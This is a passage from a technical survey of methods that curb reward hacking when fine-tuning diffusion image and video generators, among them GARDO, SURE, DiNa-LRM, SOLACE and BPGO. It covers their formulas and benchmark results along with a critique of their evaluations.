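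With PPO, using the lowest score among the reward models and penalizing variance both reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, which lowered performance. FlowRL also has a KL penalty, so its threshold isn't its only protection against reward hacking.

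### GARDO: a penalty for suspicious outputs only

GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization) uses disagreement among reward models to determine which outputs receive the KL penalty, and leaves the rewards unchanged. He et al. start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which the worse of two outputs becomes more common if the proxy reward scores it higher. They argue that the penalty only slows learning where the proxy reward ranks outputs correctly, so it should apply to outputs whose rewards are probably wrong.

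To find them, GARDO compares the proxy reward with two auxiliary reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. Their raw scores are on different scales, so it first converts each score into a win rate $w$, the share of the batch that the output beats. The uncertainty score of output $i$ is

$$U_i=w(\tilde r_i)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}w(\hat r_{k,i}),$$

where $\tilde r_i$ is the proxy reward, $\hat r_{k,i}$ is the score from auxiliary model $k$, and $K=2$. If an image beats 90% of the batch on the proxy reward but only 30% and 40% on the auxiliary scores, then $U=0.9-0.35=0.55$.

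The KL penalty then applies only to the roughly 10% of outputs with the highest scores. In the published pseudocode, GARDO selects these outputs separately for each prompt, so it penalises two or three images in a group of 24. A penalised image keeps its reward and advantage, but the penalty pulls the generator's denoising steps for that image back towards the reference model.

The score is signed, unlike a standard deviation. An image with a proxy win rate of 0.3 and auxiliary win rates of 0.9 has $U=-0.6$, so it is not penalized even though the models disagree widely. This suits a defence against reward hacking, which exploits rewards that are too high. But it does not help a good image that the proxy underrates, and training will still make that image less likely. The score also ignores disagreement between the auxiliary models, so auxiliary win rates of 0 and 0.7 have the same effect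 as two win rates of 0.35.

The term "uncertainty score" also fits $U$ poorly when the proxy follows fixed rules. When a text reader and Aesthetic Score disagree about an image, the text reader may be right about the words, and the disagreement then reflects a quality the text reader was never meant to measure. This disagreement is useful for preventing reward hacking, but it differs from what an ensemble trained on one task would measure.

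Penalizing a fixed share of each group also has drawbacks. Some images are penalized even if the models agree, and if half the group exploits the proxy, most of those images escape the penalty. GARDO adjusts the share, raising it by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds every average from the previous 20 epochs and lowering it by a tenth when the average falls below all of them.

Taken literally, this rule can't work as intended. When a reward produces no ties, the average win rate in a batch of $B$ outputs is $(B-1)/(2B)$, whatever the ranking. The averages for the proxy and auxiliary models therefore cancel, and only ties can make the mean of $U$ differ from zero. If $T$ pairs tie on the proxy reward and none on the auxiliary scores, the mean is $-T/B^2$. As a generator learns to render text perfectly, more of its images tie at the top score, which lowers the mean and can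 reduce the share of penalised images. He and colleagues report that the share stayed around 10% in practice.

### A reference model that moves

Even a selective penalty can hold back a generator that has improved far beyond its starting point. GARDO therefore replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 gradient steps if it hasn't. Liu and colleagues' survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, lists this as a moving average, but the GARDO paper describes complete resets.

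Resetting the reference model to a newer version allows rare valid outputs to become more common, whereas a fixed one keeps them rare even when their rewards match those of other outputs.

Resets also weaken the protection. Right after a reset, the generator and the reference model are identical, so the penalty is zero and grows only as the generator moves away again. Over 2,000 steps the reference model changes at least 19 times, and nothing keeps the final generator close to the original. If the generator has already developed a flaw, the next reset copies it into the reference model.

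### Giving more weight to unusual successes

GARDO's third component tries to preserve variety. DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, converts each image into a list of numbers that represents its content. The diversity score $d_i$ is the cosine distance from image $i$ to the most similar image in its group. GARDO then changes the advantages as follows:

$$A_i^{\text{shaped}}=\begin{cases}d_i\,A_i & \text{if }A_i>0,\\ A_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

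Suppose two images both have an advantage of 1, with diversity scores of 0.05 and 0.20. The more unusual image now has four times as much influence. An image with an exact duplicate in the group has no influence. Negative advantages stay the same, so the generator can't benefit from producing strange images that score badly.

He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the rewards of diverse, high-quality images, but in absolute terms the formula probably shrinks them. Before training, the average distance between images for the same prompt was about 0.22, and the distance to the nearest neighbour must usually be smaller. Unless the code rescales these distances, most positive advantages shrink to less than a quarter of their size while negative ones stay the same. Some of the effect on variety could come from this shift in weight towards negative advantages, because avoiding bad images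 doesn't concentrate the generator on any particular good one.

In a small demonstration, He and colleagues trained a simple diffusion model to find several separate clusters of high-reward points, one of which had a tenth of the density of the others before training. A strong KL penalty kept the model from improving, and a weak one made it collapse onto only a few clusters. The full method found every cluster and reached the maximum reward. Diversity scaling alone also found the rare cluster.

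### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

The main experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The last four columns come from 200 prompts in DrawBench, with four images each. CLIPScore is CLIP's measure of how well the image matches its prompt, and diversity is the average DINOv3 distance between images for one prompt, multiplied by 100:

| Trained on GenEval | GenEval | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
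|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, uniform KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.5 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity scaling | 0.95 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned the task as well as unpenalised GRPO and avoided about 86% of the drop in the HPSv3 score. Without diversity scaling it avoided about 63%, so the selective penalty and the resets account for most of the improvement. The HPSv3 score still ended below its starting value, so GARDO reduced reward hacking on this task but did not fully prevent it.

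The results for text rendering were better:

| Trained on text rendering | Steps | Text accuracy | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.58 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO, uniform KL penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity scaling | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
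| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 28.7 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

After 600 steps, GARDO had nearly the same text accuracy as unpenalised GRPO, with no loss in HPSv3 score. Another 800 steps raised accuracy to 0.96, but PickScore, HPSv3 and diversity fell slightly, and the GenEval score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A reference model that is updated along with the generator would allow this kind of slow decline.

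The uniform penalty looks worst when every method trains for the same number of steps. In the original Flow-GRPO experiments, a generator with a uniform penalty also reached 0.95 on GenEval with almost no loss of image quality, but it needed longer training. GARDO's demonstrated advantage is therefore mainly faster training.

These experiments also don't show that the uncertainty score identifies the right images to penalise. GARDO applies a penalty of 0.04 to about 10% of images, which averages 0.004 per image. The uniform-penalty run applied 0.01 to every image, two and a half times as much in total, and never updated its reference model. GARDO may have learned faster because its overall penalty was weaker or because its reference model was reset. Applying the same penalty to a random 10% of images, with the same resets, would show whether the selection matters. He and colleagues do show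 examples of penalised images with high proxy rewards and low scores on other metrics, which suggests that the score identifies at least some of the right ones.

They also compared GARDO with training on a weighted sum of rewards (80% text accuracy, 10% Aesthetic Score and 10% ImageReward). Text accuracy rose much more slowly with the weighted sum. Other researchers report that combining rewards has only limited benefits. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPS and an object detector together, the images were still oversaturated and contained structural defects. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on several rewards delays reward hacking without eliminating it, and recommends stopping training early.

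### Which metrics were really unseen?

GARDO lists Aesthetic Score and ImageReward among its "unseen" metrics, but they aren't fully held out. Although training doesn't maximise them, it uses low scores on them to help choose which images to penalise. PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv3 played no part in training, so they are cleaner tests.

The difference affects the GenEval result. The scores from both auxiliary models rose, Aesthetic Score from 5.07 to 5.09 and ImageReward from 0.83 to 0.95. Of the three cleaner metrics, only CLIPScore rose. On text rendering, none of those three was lower after 600 steps than before training.

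Diversity isn't an independent measure either, because DINOv3 supplies the distances used both to train GARDO and to evaluate it. Training raised the diversity score to 24.95, but a different vision model or human judges would be a stronger test of variety. Human judges could also check for defects that the automatic metrics miss, including the malformed limbs that Aesthetic Score often fails to penalise.

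### Other tasks, algorithms and generators

In a counting test, He and colleagues trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten or eleven, which the original generator almost never managed. The generator trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time and eleven 18% of the time, compared with 28% and 15% for unpenalised GRPO. They present this as new behaviour made possible by relaxing the penalty. However, GRPO with a uniform penalty of 0.01 did almost as well as unpenalised GRPO, at 27% and 15%, so a penalty of that size made little difference.

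GARDO also works with DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that adjusts the generator's predicted velocities directly and needs no probability ratios. After 400 steps, GARDO scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3. A uniform penalty scored 0.72 on GenEval and 11.51 on HPSv3 after 400 steps, and 0.90 and 10.04 after 1,200. This is stronger evidence than the GRPO comparison, since GARDO did better on both measures even when the uniform penalty had three times as many steps. GARDO's diversity score of 14.57 was higher than the other methods' scores but still a third below the original generator's 21.84.

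The experiment on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, used HPSv2 as the proxy reward. He and colleagues report that GARDO learned faster than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty and did better than both Flow-GRPO and the original model on unseen rewards. This experiment comes closest to the problem of uncertain rewards, because HPSv2 and ImageReward are both learned predictors of human preference, and a gap between them may reflect a real error in either. The reward models are also most likely to share errors in this experiment.

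### Video and later work

He and colleagues say GARDO's main limitation is that it needs auxiliary reward models, and they leave open whether the method can scale to video. Aesthetic Score and ImageReward are small networks that score still images. They could score individual video frames, but they would miss jerky or impossible motion. Suitable video models would need more compute, and fewer are available. DINOv3 also compares images, so measuring the variety of motion would require a different network.

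No later work seems to have tested GARDO on video. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for complicating the system with extra modules or training losses. Its method uses a single reward model and makes small changes to the image and to the model's weights, so that training relies less on scores that are easily disturbed.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, dispense with auxiliary models altogether. They argue that removing the division by the group's standard deviation isn't enough, and give large reward gaps extra weight:

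$$A_i=\operatorname{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma},$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the output's distance from the group's mean reward. They then normalise across the batch. With $\gamma=1$, a gap ten times larger has a hundred times the influence. Using the same rewards, this method raised FLUX's GenEval score to 0.67, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO.

Sun and colleagues consider large advantages safer and amplify them, whereas GARDO penalises a high proxy reward when the auxiliary models don't support it. Amplifying large advantages makes sense if most reward errors are small and random, but it magnifies the worst errors if the reward model greatly overrates a few images. Sun and colleagues compared their method only with DanceGRPO, and only on still images, so their experiments don't show how it would perform against GARDO.

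## Can a model report its own uncertainty?

Scoring every output with several reward models takes a lot of compute. A single reward model that outputs both a score and an estimate of the score's uncertainty takes less. Generator training can then give uncertain scores less influence. This helps only if the estimate reflects the reward model's real errors, and preference labels contain limited information about those errors.

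### Scores with a spread

The Bradley-Terry model gives each output one fixed score. Louis Thurstone's model of paired comparisons, published in 1927, treats an output's appeal as random. In each comparison, output $a$'s appeal is a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, output $b$'s is an independent draw from its own distribution, and the higher draw wins. The difference between the draws is also normal, so

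$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

If two outputs' mean rewards differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the output with the higher mean wins about 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it wins about 64% of the time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 always gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance of winning.

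Giving each picture its own standard deviation can capture patterns that single scores can't. Suppose three pictures have mean scores of 0, 1 and 2. The middle picture has a standard deviation of 2 because people react to it very differently, and the other two have 0.5. The middle picture then beats the worst 69% of the time and loses to the best equally often, but the best beats the worst 99.8% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores that fit the two 69% results would predict that the best beats the worst only 83% of the time.

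### What comparisons can determine

When 60% of people prefer one picture of a bat to another, Thurstone's formula determines only the ratio of the gap between the pictures' mean scores to their combined standard deviation, which is about 0.25. A gap of 0.25 with a combined variance of 1 fits the data, and so does a gap of 1 with a combined variance of about 16. Even if the gap were known, one pair would determine only the sum of the two variances, not which picture's score is more uncertain.

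Overlapping comparisons provide more information. A set of $n$ outputs has $n$ means and $n$ variances, but shifting all the means equally or rescaling everything changes no prediction, which leaves $2n-2$ unknowns. Comparing every pair gives $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities, so at least four outputs are needed to determine the unknowns. But estimating each probability would take many votes on the same pair, and preference datasets often contain only one label per pair.

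Reward networks avoid this problem by predicting the variance from the output and the prompt. If the labels for crowded scenes are often hard to predict, the network can learn to give crowded scenes a high variance.

The network's predicted variance mostly measures ambiguity, because it grows where the training labels are unpredictable. It doesn't reliably measure model uncertainty. For outputs unlike the training data, the network has to extrapolate both the score and the variance, so it may give a wrong score with a small variance.

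### HPSv3: learning from filtered labels

Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and trained all of its parameters. A small network on top produces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each image. The predicted preference is an average over possible scores:

$$P(a\succ b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}\right],\qquad r_a\sim\mathcal N(\mu_a,\sigma_a^2),\quad r_b\sim\mathcal N(\mu_b,\sigma_b^2).$$

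Training uses the same negative-logarithm loss as Bradley-Terry. The formula differs slightly from Thurstone's because the logistic function adds uncertainty of its own. With both standard deviations at zero, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. For a gap of 1 between the mean rewards, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring output is preferred is about 71% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 62% when both are 2.

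Ma and colleagues found that replacing the ordinary loss with this one on the same network raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on ImageReward's test set, 2.2 on PickScore's, 0.1 on HPSv2's and 0.6 on HPSv3's. Using a larger network had a much bigger effect. Replacing the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL with the seven-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on HPSv3's test set by 10.6 points.

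The new loss is meant to handle inconsistent annotators, but Ma and colleagues had already filtered out most of the pairs on which annotators disagreed, so $\sigma$ was trained on few examples of human disagreement.

### DiNa-LRM: uncertainty from noise

HPSv3 needs a finished image. Most current generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and decode it only at the end. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) score the latent directly with a reward model called DiNa-LRM, which takes features from the layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and passes them to a small scoring network. They trained it on about 800,000 comparisons from HPSv3's dataset, with random amounts of noise added to the latents.

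A noisier latent shows less of the image, so DiNa-LRM assumes that its score is less certain. At noise level $t$, where 0 is a clean latent and 1 is pure noise, every output has the variance

$$\sigma^2(t)=2t^2+0.01.$$

In Thurstone's formula, a score gap of 1 then means that the higher-scored output is almost certain to be preferred at $t=0$, with the probability falling to 89% at $t=0.4$ and 73% at $t=0.8$. The loss is $1-\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the probability given to the human choice. It can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from a wrong label.

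Replacing a constant variance with a noise-dependent one raised average accuracy on four test sets from 70.68% to 71.49%. The gain came from HPSv2's test set, where accuracy rose from 78.72% to 82.13%. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the other three sets. Combining features from three noise levels raised the average to 72.48%.

The variance comes from a fixed formula, so it can't show which of two outputs has the less reliable score. It also isn't used when the reward model trains a generator. In a long Flow-GRPO run with DiNa-LRM as the reward, the generator began adding people who weren't in the prompt and drifting towards an anime style.

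DiNa-LRM's clearest advantage is its lower memory use. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator by following the reward's gradient, peak memory use was 51.4% lower with DiNa-LRM than with HPSv3.

### SURE: a variance for each output

Two latents with the same amount of noise can differ in how much they reveal. One may already show a clear subject while the other is still ambiguous. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, therefore add a learned term to the noise-based variance. Their method, SURE, appeared in August 2026. For output $i$ at noise level $t$, the total variance is

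$$V_i=2t^2+\sigma_0^2+v_i,$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is a small constant and $v_i$ is a positive number that the network predicts from the latent, the prompt and the noise level. The network again consists of a generator's own layers with a small scoring network on top. It learns from ordinary preference pairs, with no labels for confidence.

Training adjusts the variance according to whether the network ranks each training pair correctly. If the ranking is correct, training reduces the combined variance, which raises the predicted probability of the human choice. If the ranking is wrong, training increases the variance, which moves the prediction closer to 50% and lowers the loss. Each pair pushes the variances of both outputs equally, so only patterns across many pairs can separate them.

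A reward network that predicts its own uncertainty could lower its loss on mistakes by predicting high variance for everything. To prevent this, Li and colleagues add a penalty on the logarithm of the variance. They also penalize the network when the preferred output's score doesn't lead by a minimum margin, and add a third penalty to keep scores near zero. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the base, the full loss gave an average accuracy of 73.54%. Removing the variance penalty lowered it to 68.72%, and using the preference loss alone gave 52.00%, close to chance.

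The variance penalty and the margin penalty both push the model towards confident predictions, even for pairs that people disagree about. The predicted probabilities may therefore be too extreme, even if the variances are ranked roughly correctly.

Li and colleagues compare the three designs on test sets from ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3, and on GenAI-Bench, which comes from an open evaluation platform:

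| Pairwise accuracy | Base network | ImageReward | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.03% | 85.36% | 76.03% | 70.95% | 74.84% |
| DiNa-LRM | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.34% | 82.13% | 75.04% | 68.43% | 71.49% |
| SURE | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 61.85% | 83.93% | 75.11% | 73.26% | 73.54% |

SURE also did better than DiNa-LRM on average when both used FLUX (72.17% against 69.87%) or Z-Image-Turbo, another image generator (70.70% against 70.17%). But SURE has a different loss with extra penalties. Testing a version with those penalties but no learned variance would show how much the variance contributes.

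For video, Li and colleagues built the SURE reward model on the 14-billion-parameter version of the generator Wan2.1. It reached 72.31% accuracy on 820 comparisons from VisionReward's dataset, against 72.03% for VisionReward. That lead is about two comparisons, so the models are effectively tied, but SURE doesn't need to decode the video.

### From variance to weight

SURE then freezes the reward model and uses it to train the generator. At selected denoising steps, training works as follows:

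1. The generator takes one denoising step from its current latents.
2. The reward model gives each new latent a mean score $\mu_i$ and a total variance $V_i$.
3. The algorithm computes each latent's reliability, $s_i=1/\sqrt{V_i}$, and compares it with the average $\bar s$ across the batch at the same step.
4. It turns the result into a weight:

$$\omega_i=\omega_0+\lambda\,\min\big(\max(s_i/\bar s-1,\;0),\;B\big).$$

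5. It adjusts the generator to increase the average of $\omega_i\mu_i$, then continues sampling.

The base weight $\omega_0$ applies to every output, $\lambda$ scales the bonus for above-average reliability, and $B$ caps that bonus. If four latents have variances of 0.25, 1, 1 and 4, their reliabilities are 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, with an average of 1.125. With $\omega_0=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $B=0.5$, the weights are 1.5, 1, 1 and 1. The most uncertain latent has the same weight as the two moderately uncertain ones because the formula doesn't penalize below-average reliability. If $\omega_0$ were 0, only the first latent would influence the generator.

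The batch can include several prompts, so the bonus may also shift training towards prompts that are easy to score.

The weight makes little difference at noisy steps, where the noise term dominates the variance. If two latents have learned variances of 0.07 and 0.24, and $\sigma_0^2$ is negligible, their reliabilities differ by about 46% at a noise level of 0.2 but only 6% at 0.8.

### Why the weight stays outside the gradient

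SURE uses the gradient of the reward, whereas GRPO needs only its value. In SURE, the reward network's gradient shows how to change each latent to raise its score, and backpropagation carries it through one denoising step into the generator. SURE needs only a single output and no added randomness in the sampler. But the reward network must be differentiable, and following its gradient can raise the score without improving the image.

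If $\phi$ stands for the generator's parameters, the gradient of the weighted score has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial(\omega\mu)}{\partial\phi}=\omega\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial\phi}+\mu\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial\phi}.$$

The second part would train the generator to alter the reward model's confidence. It would favour latents with low predicted variance when the score is positive and high predicted variance when the score is negative, whether or not those latents were better. SURE detaches the weight $\omega$, treating it as a constant when computing the gradient, so only the first part remains.

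What the variance measures still doesn't match how SURE uses it, because the variance comes from learning to rank pairs, but the update follows the slope of the score. A reward model could rank a latent correctly and confidently while the slope of its score points towards oversaturated colours.

### Results of training with SURE

Li and colleagues trained three image generators and judged them with held-out metrics. The table shows two of the generators. ViPO is a method that spreads the reward unevenly across parts of the image, and the DiNa-LRM row shows generators trained with DiNa-LRM as the reward:

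| | SD 3.5 Medium: HPSv2.1 | SD 3.5 Medium: ImageReward | SD 3.5 Medium: PickScore | FLUX: HPSv2.1 | FLUX: ImageReward | FLUX: PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2890 | 1.068 | 22.40 | 0.2920 | 0.8566 | 22.36 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.3024 | 1.112 | 22.46 | 0.3127 | 0.9882 | 22.18 |
| DiNa-LRM | 0.3146 | 1.200 | 22.61 | 0.3102 | 1.093 | 22.47 |
| ViPO | 0.3223 | 1.318 | 22.71 | 0.3025 | 0.9513 | 22.51 |
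| SURE | 0.3375 | 1.370 | 22.73 | 0.3351 | 1.126 | 22.49 |

SURE came first in every comparison except PickScore on FLUX. The three metrics are all learned predictors of human preference, so they may share errors with SURE's reward model. The published results also probably contain a copying error, because the baseline LPO has the same three scores on FLUX as on Z-Image-Turbo.

With DiNa-LRM as the reward, the HPSv3 score began to fall while the proxy reward kept rising, a sign of reward hacking. With SURE, the two rose together for longer. Li and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty weights, but SURE's reward model is also more accurate. The main paper doesn't include a run with SURE's reward model and equal weights, which would isolate the effect of weighting.

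For video, the researchers trained Wan2.1 and tested it on VBench, a benchmark with separate scores for video quality and for how well the content matches the prompt:

| VBench | Quality | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8336 | 0.7120 | 0.8092 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.8378 | 0.6969 | 0.8096 |
| ViPO | 0.8390 | 0.7101 | 0.8132 |
| SURE | 0.8548 | 0.7596 | 0.8357 |

The score for spatial relations rose from 0.7294 to 0.8621, and the score for scenes with multiple objects from 0.6996 to 0.8041. Two other baselines, Video-DPO and HY-PRFL, both have a published total of 0.8248, but their component scores give about 0.819 and 0.818 under the weighting that fits the other rows. If the component scores are right, SURE's lead is larger than the published totals show. These results don't separate the effect of the weight from the effect of the new reward model.

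### Checking the variance

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. To test this, researchers can group pairs of outputs by predicted probability. Among pairs where the model gives one output about a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that output about 70% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident.

Another test is to drop the pairs with the highest predicted variance and measure accuracy on the rest. Accuracy should rise as more of these pairs are dropped. This tests only whether the variances are in a useful order, because doubling every variance would change the predicted probabilities but not the result.

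The main HPSv3 paper reports accuracy but neither of these tests. For DiNa-LRM, Liu and colleagues added fresh random noise ten times to each of 1,000 pairs and checked whether the ranking changed. At a noise level of 0.4, the less common ranking appeared in only 2.3% of draws on average. They conclude that the scores are reliable, but DiNa-LRM ranks about a quarter of the pairs in HPSv3's test set incorrectly. Most of its mistakes must therefore be consistent, so repeating the measurement won't reveal them.

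Li and colleagues ran the second test on 2,000 pairs. SURE ranked 79.40% correctly overall and 90.10% of the half with lower learned variance, which implies about 69% for the other half. A randomly chosen wrong ranking had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct one 69% of the time. The variance was also higher for pairs with low human confidence, which fits the idea that it measures ambiguity.

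However, these pairs came from SURE's training data, where the loss directly reduces the variance of correctly ranked pairs and increases it for the others, so some of the association comes from training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't establish calibration on new data and leave calibration on unfamiliar outputs to future work. It would also help to know whether the variance predicts mistakes better than the score gap does, since close scores already suggest a possible mistake in an ordinary reward model.

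A narrow spread of scores within a group of images may be a sign that the images are unlike those the reward model was trained on. *HPSv3++* (2026), which extends HPSv3 but returns to a single score per image, reports some evidence for this. HPSv3's scores had an average standard deviation of 3.53 within groups of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose images were in its training data, and 2.79 for Qwen-Image, a newer generator whose images were not. After further training on labelled Qwen-Image pairs, the Qwen-Image figure doubled to 5.63, while the Stable Diffusion figure barely changed. GRPO discards this information when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

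A wide spread of scores doesn't prove that they are reliable, as the final version of HPSv3++ shows. Part of its training deliberately widens the spread on unlabelled images, especially for later stages of reinforcement learning. Changing only the training stage given as input, with the images fixed, raised the spread for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.72 to 1.05. If those scores were converted to Bradley-Terry probabilities, the predictions would become more confident with no new evidence about the images. The scores can still be useful for training. In a test with 100 prompts, 12 annotators preferred images from Qwen-Image trained with HPSv3++ to images from the same model trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons.

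### When confidence is the reward

A generator's confidence in its own image is different from a reward model's confidence in a score. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, use the generator's confidence as the reward itself. Their method, SOLACE, needs no reward model or preference labels. Like the reward that Lee and colleagues tested, it depends on how accurately the generator identifies noise added to its finished output. If the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise, the reward is

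$$R=-\log(\text{error}+\delta),$$

averaged over several noise levels, where $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. SOLACE uses eight noise samples per latent and trains with Flow-GRPO.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way raised its GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and its text-rendering accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67. Human preference scores hardly changed. For example, PickScore rose from 22.34 to 22.41 and HPSv2.1 fell from 0.279 to 0.278. Kim and Cho also measured variety with CLIP and found no loss. On FLUX, text-rendering accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.65, but GenEval stayed at 0.66.

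SOLACE can also repair some of the damage from training on another reward. After training the generator on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, its GenEval score was only 0.54. Further training with SOLACE raised that score to 0.77 but lowered PickScore from 23.50 to 22.73.

These gains contrast with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose images became simpler and less accurate. Kim and Cho saw a related failure in some runs. Average confidence rose sharply and stayed high, which they call an "overconfidence spike", and the generator then produced blank or textureless images. These images earned a high reward because noise is very easy to identify in a flat image.

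The collapse occurred when Kim and Cho trained on more than the last 60% of the denoising steps, and also when they generated the training images without classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. A KL penalty alone didn't prevent it. Their final method trains only on the last 60% of the steps and uses guidance to generate images but not to measure confidence. These safeguards may explain why SOLACE improved the generator while the reward in Lee and colleagues' experiment did not.

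Confidence weights can create a similar incentive in GRPO, even when confidence isn't the reward. If two images have the same positive advantage but confidence weights of 0.9 and 0.3, multiplying each advantage by its weight reinforces the first image three times as strongly. Over many updates, high-confidence images can become more common even if they are no better. Detaching the weight doesn't remove this effect, because GRPO uses the weight's value and doesn't use its gradient. Errors in the confidence estimate can therefore influence what the generator learns to produce.

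## How does a prior anchor decide which rewards to trust?

Ensembles and learned variances both need more than a single score from a reward model. BPGO (Bayesian Prior-Guided Optimization), the GRPO variant from *Learning What to Trust*, needs only the ordinary score and a prior anchor, which is an expected score to compare it with. BPGO gives a group of outputs more influence if its average reward is above the prior and less if below. It also uses the prior to reshape the rewards within each group. Liu and colleagues released a preprint in November 2025 and presented the method at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026.

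Liu and colleagues' method assumes that an average reward above the prior is a sign that the group's rewards are reliable, and that an average below it is a sign of ambiguity or of uncertainty in the reward model.

### Where the prior comes from

Liu and colleagues use a different prior for each of three tasks:

| Task | Generator | Reward model | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | VideoCLIP-XL | Rewards of the starting model's own videos |
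| Image-to-video | Wan2.2 (14 billion parameters) | VideoCLIP-XL | How well the first frame matches the text |
| Text-to-image | FLUX | HPSv2 | Running mean of group rewards |

For text-to-video, the prior records how well the generator did before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.438 between these priors and the rewards during training, so the prior must vary from prompt to prompt. They take the correlation as evidence that the priors reflect semantic quality. But the same reward model produced both the priors and the rewards, so a prompt that it always underrates would also contribute to the correlation.

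In image-to-video generation, the user supplies the first frame along with the text. Liu and colleagues reason that the finished video should match the text at least as well as that frame does. This prior is easier to beat when the frame matches the text poorly. A frame may lack something the text mentions, because they removed objects from the first frames to make the task harder. A single frame also can't show a gymnast completing two rotations.

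For text-to-image generation, the prior is a running mean of the rewards from earlier groups. It almost certainly mixes different prompts, because training lasts only 200 steps and draws on more than 10,000 prompts, so few prompts can come up often enough to have a useful average of their own. This prior also changes during training, rising if the generator improves, whereas the other two priors stay fixed.

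### Weighting whole groups

Liu and colleagues call the group weight Reliability-Adaptive Scaling (RAS). If $\bar R_i$ is the mean reward of group $i$, the weight is

$$w_i=1+\alpha\left[\,2\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\big(k(\bar R_i-R_{\text{prior}})\big)-1\,\right],\qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A group whose mean equals the prior has a weight of 1. The constant $\alpha$ limits how far the weight can move from 1, and $k$ sets how quickly the weight approaches that limit as the group's mean moves away from the prior. With $\alpha=0.5$, the value that Liu and colleagues prefer, every weight lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The preprint gives no value for $k$. With an illustrative $k=10$, a group whose mean is 0.1 above the prior has a weight of about 1.23, and one 0.1 below has a weight of about 0.77.

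A suitable $k$ depends on the reward model. Differences between HPSv2 scores are small, and with $k=10$ a lead of 0.02 over the prior gives a weight of only 1.05. HPSv3 scores vary much more, and with the same $k$ a lead of 2 would give the maximum weight of 1.5.

The weight multiplies the group's entire GRPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RAS},i}=w_i\,\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO},i}.$$

Every advantage in the group therefore changes by the same factor. Advantages of −1, 0 and 1 become −1.23, 0 and 1.23 in the first group, and −0.77, 0 and 0.77 in the second. The ranking of the outputs and the direction of the group's update stay the same. A high weight makes training push harder both towards the group's best outputs and away from its worst.

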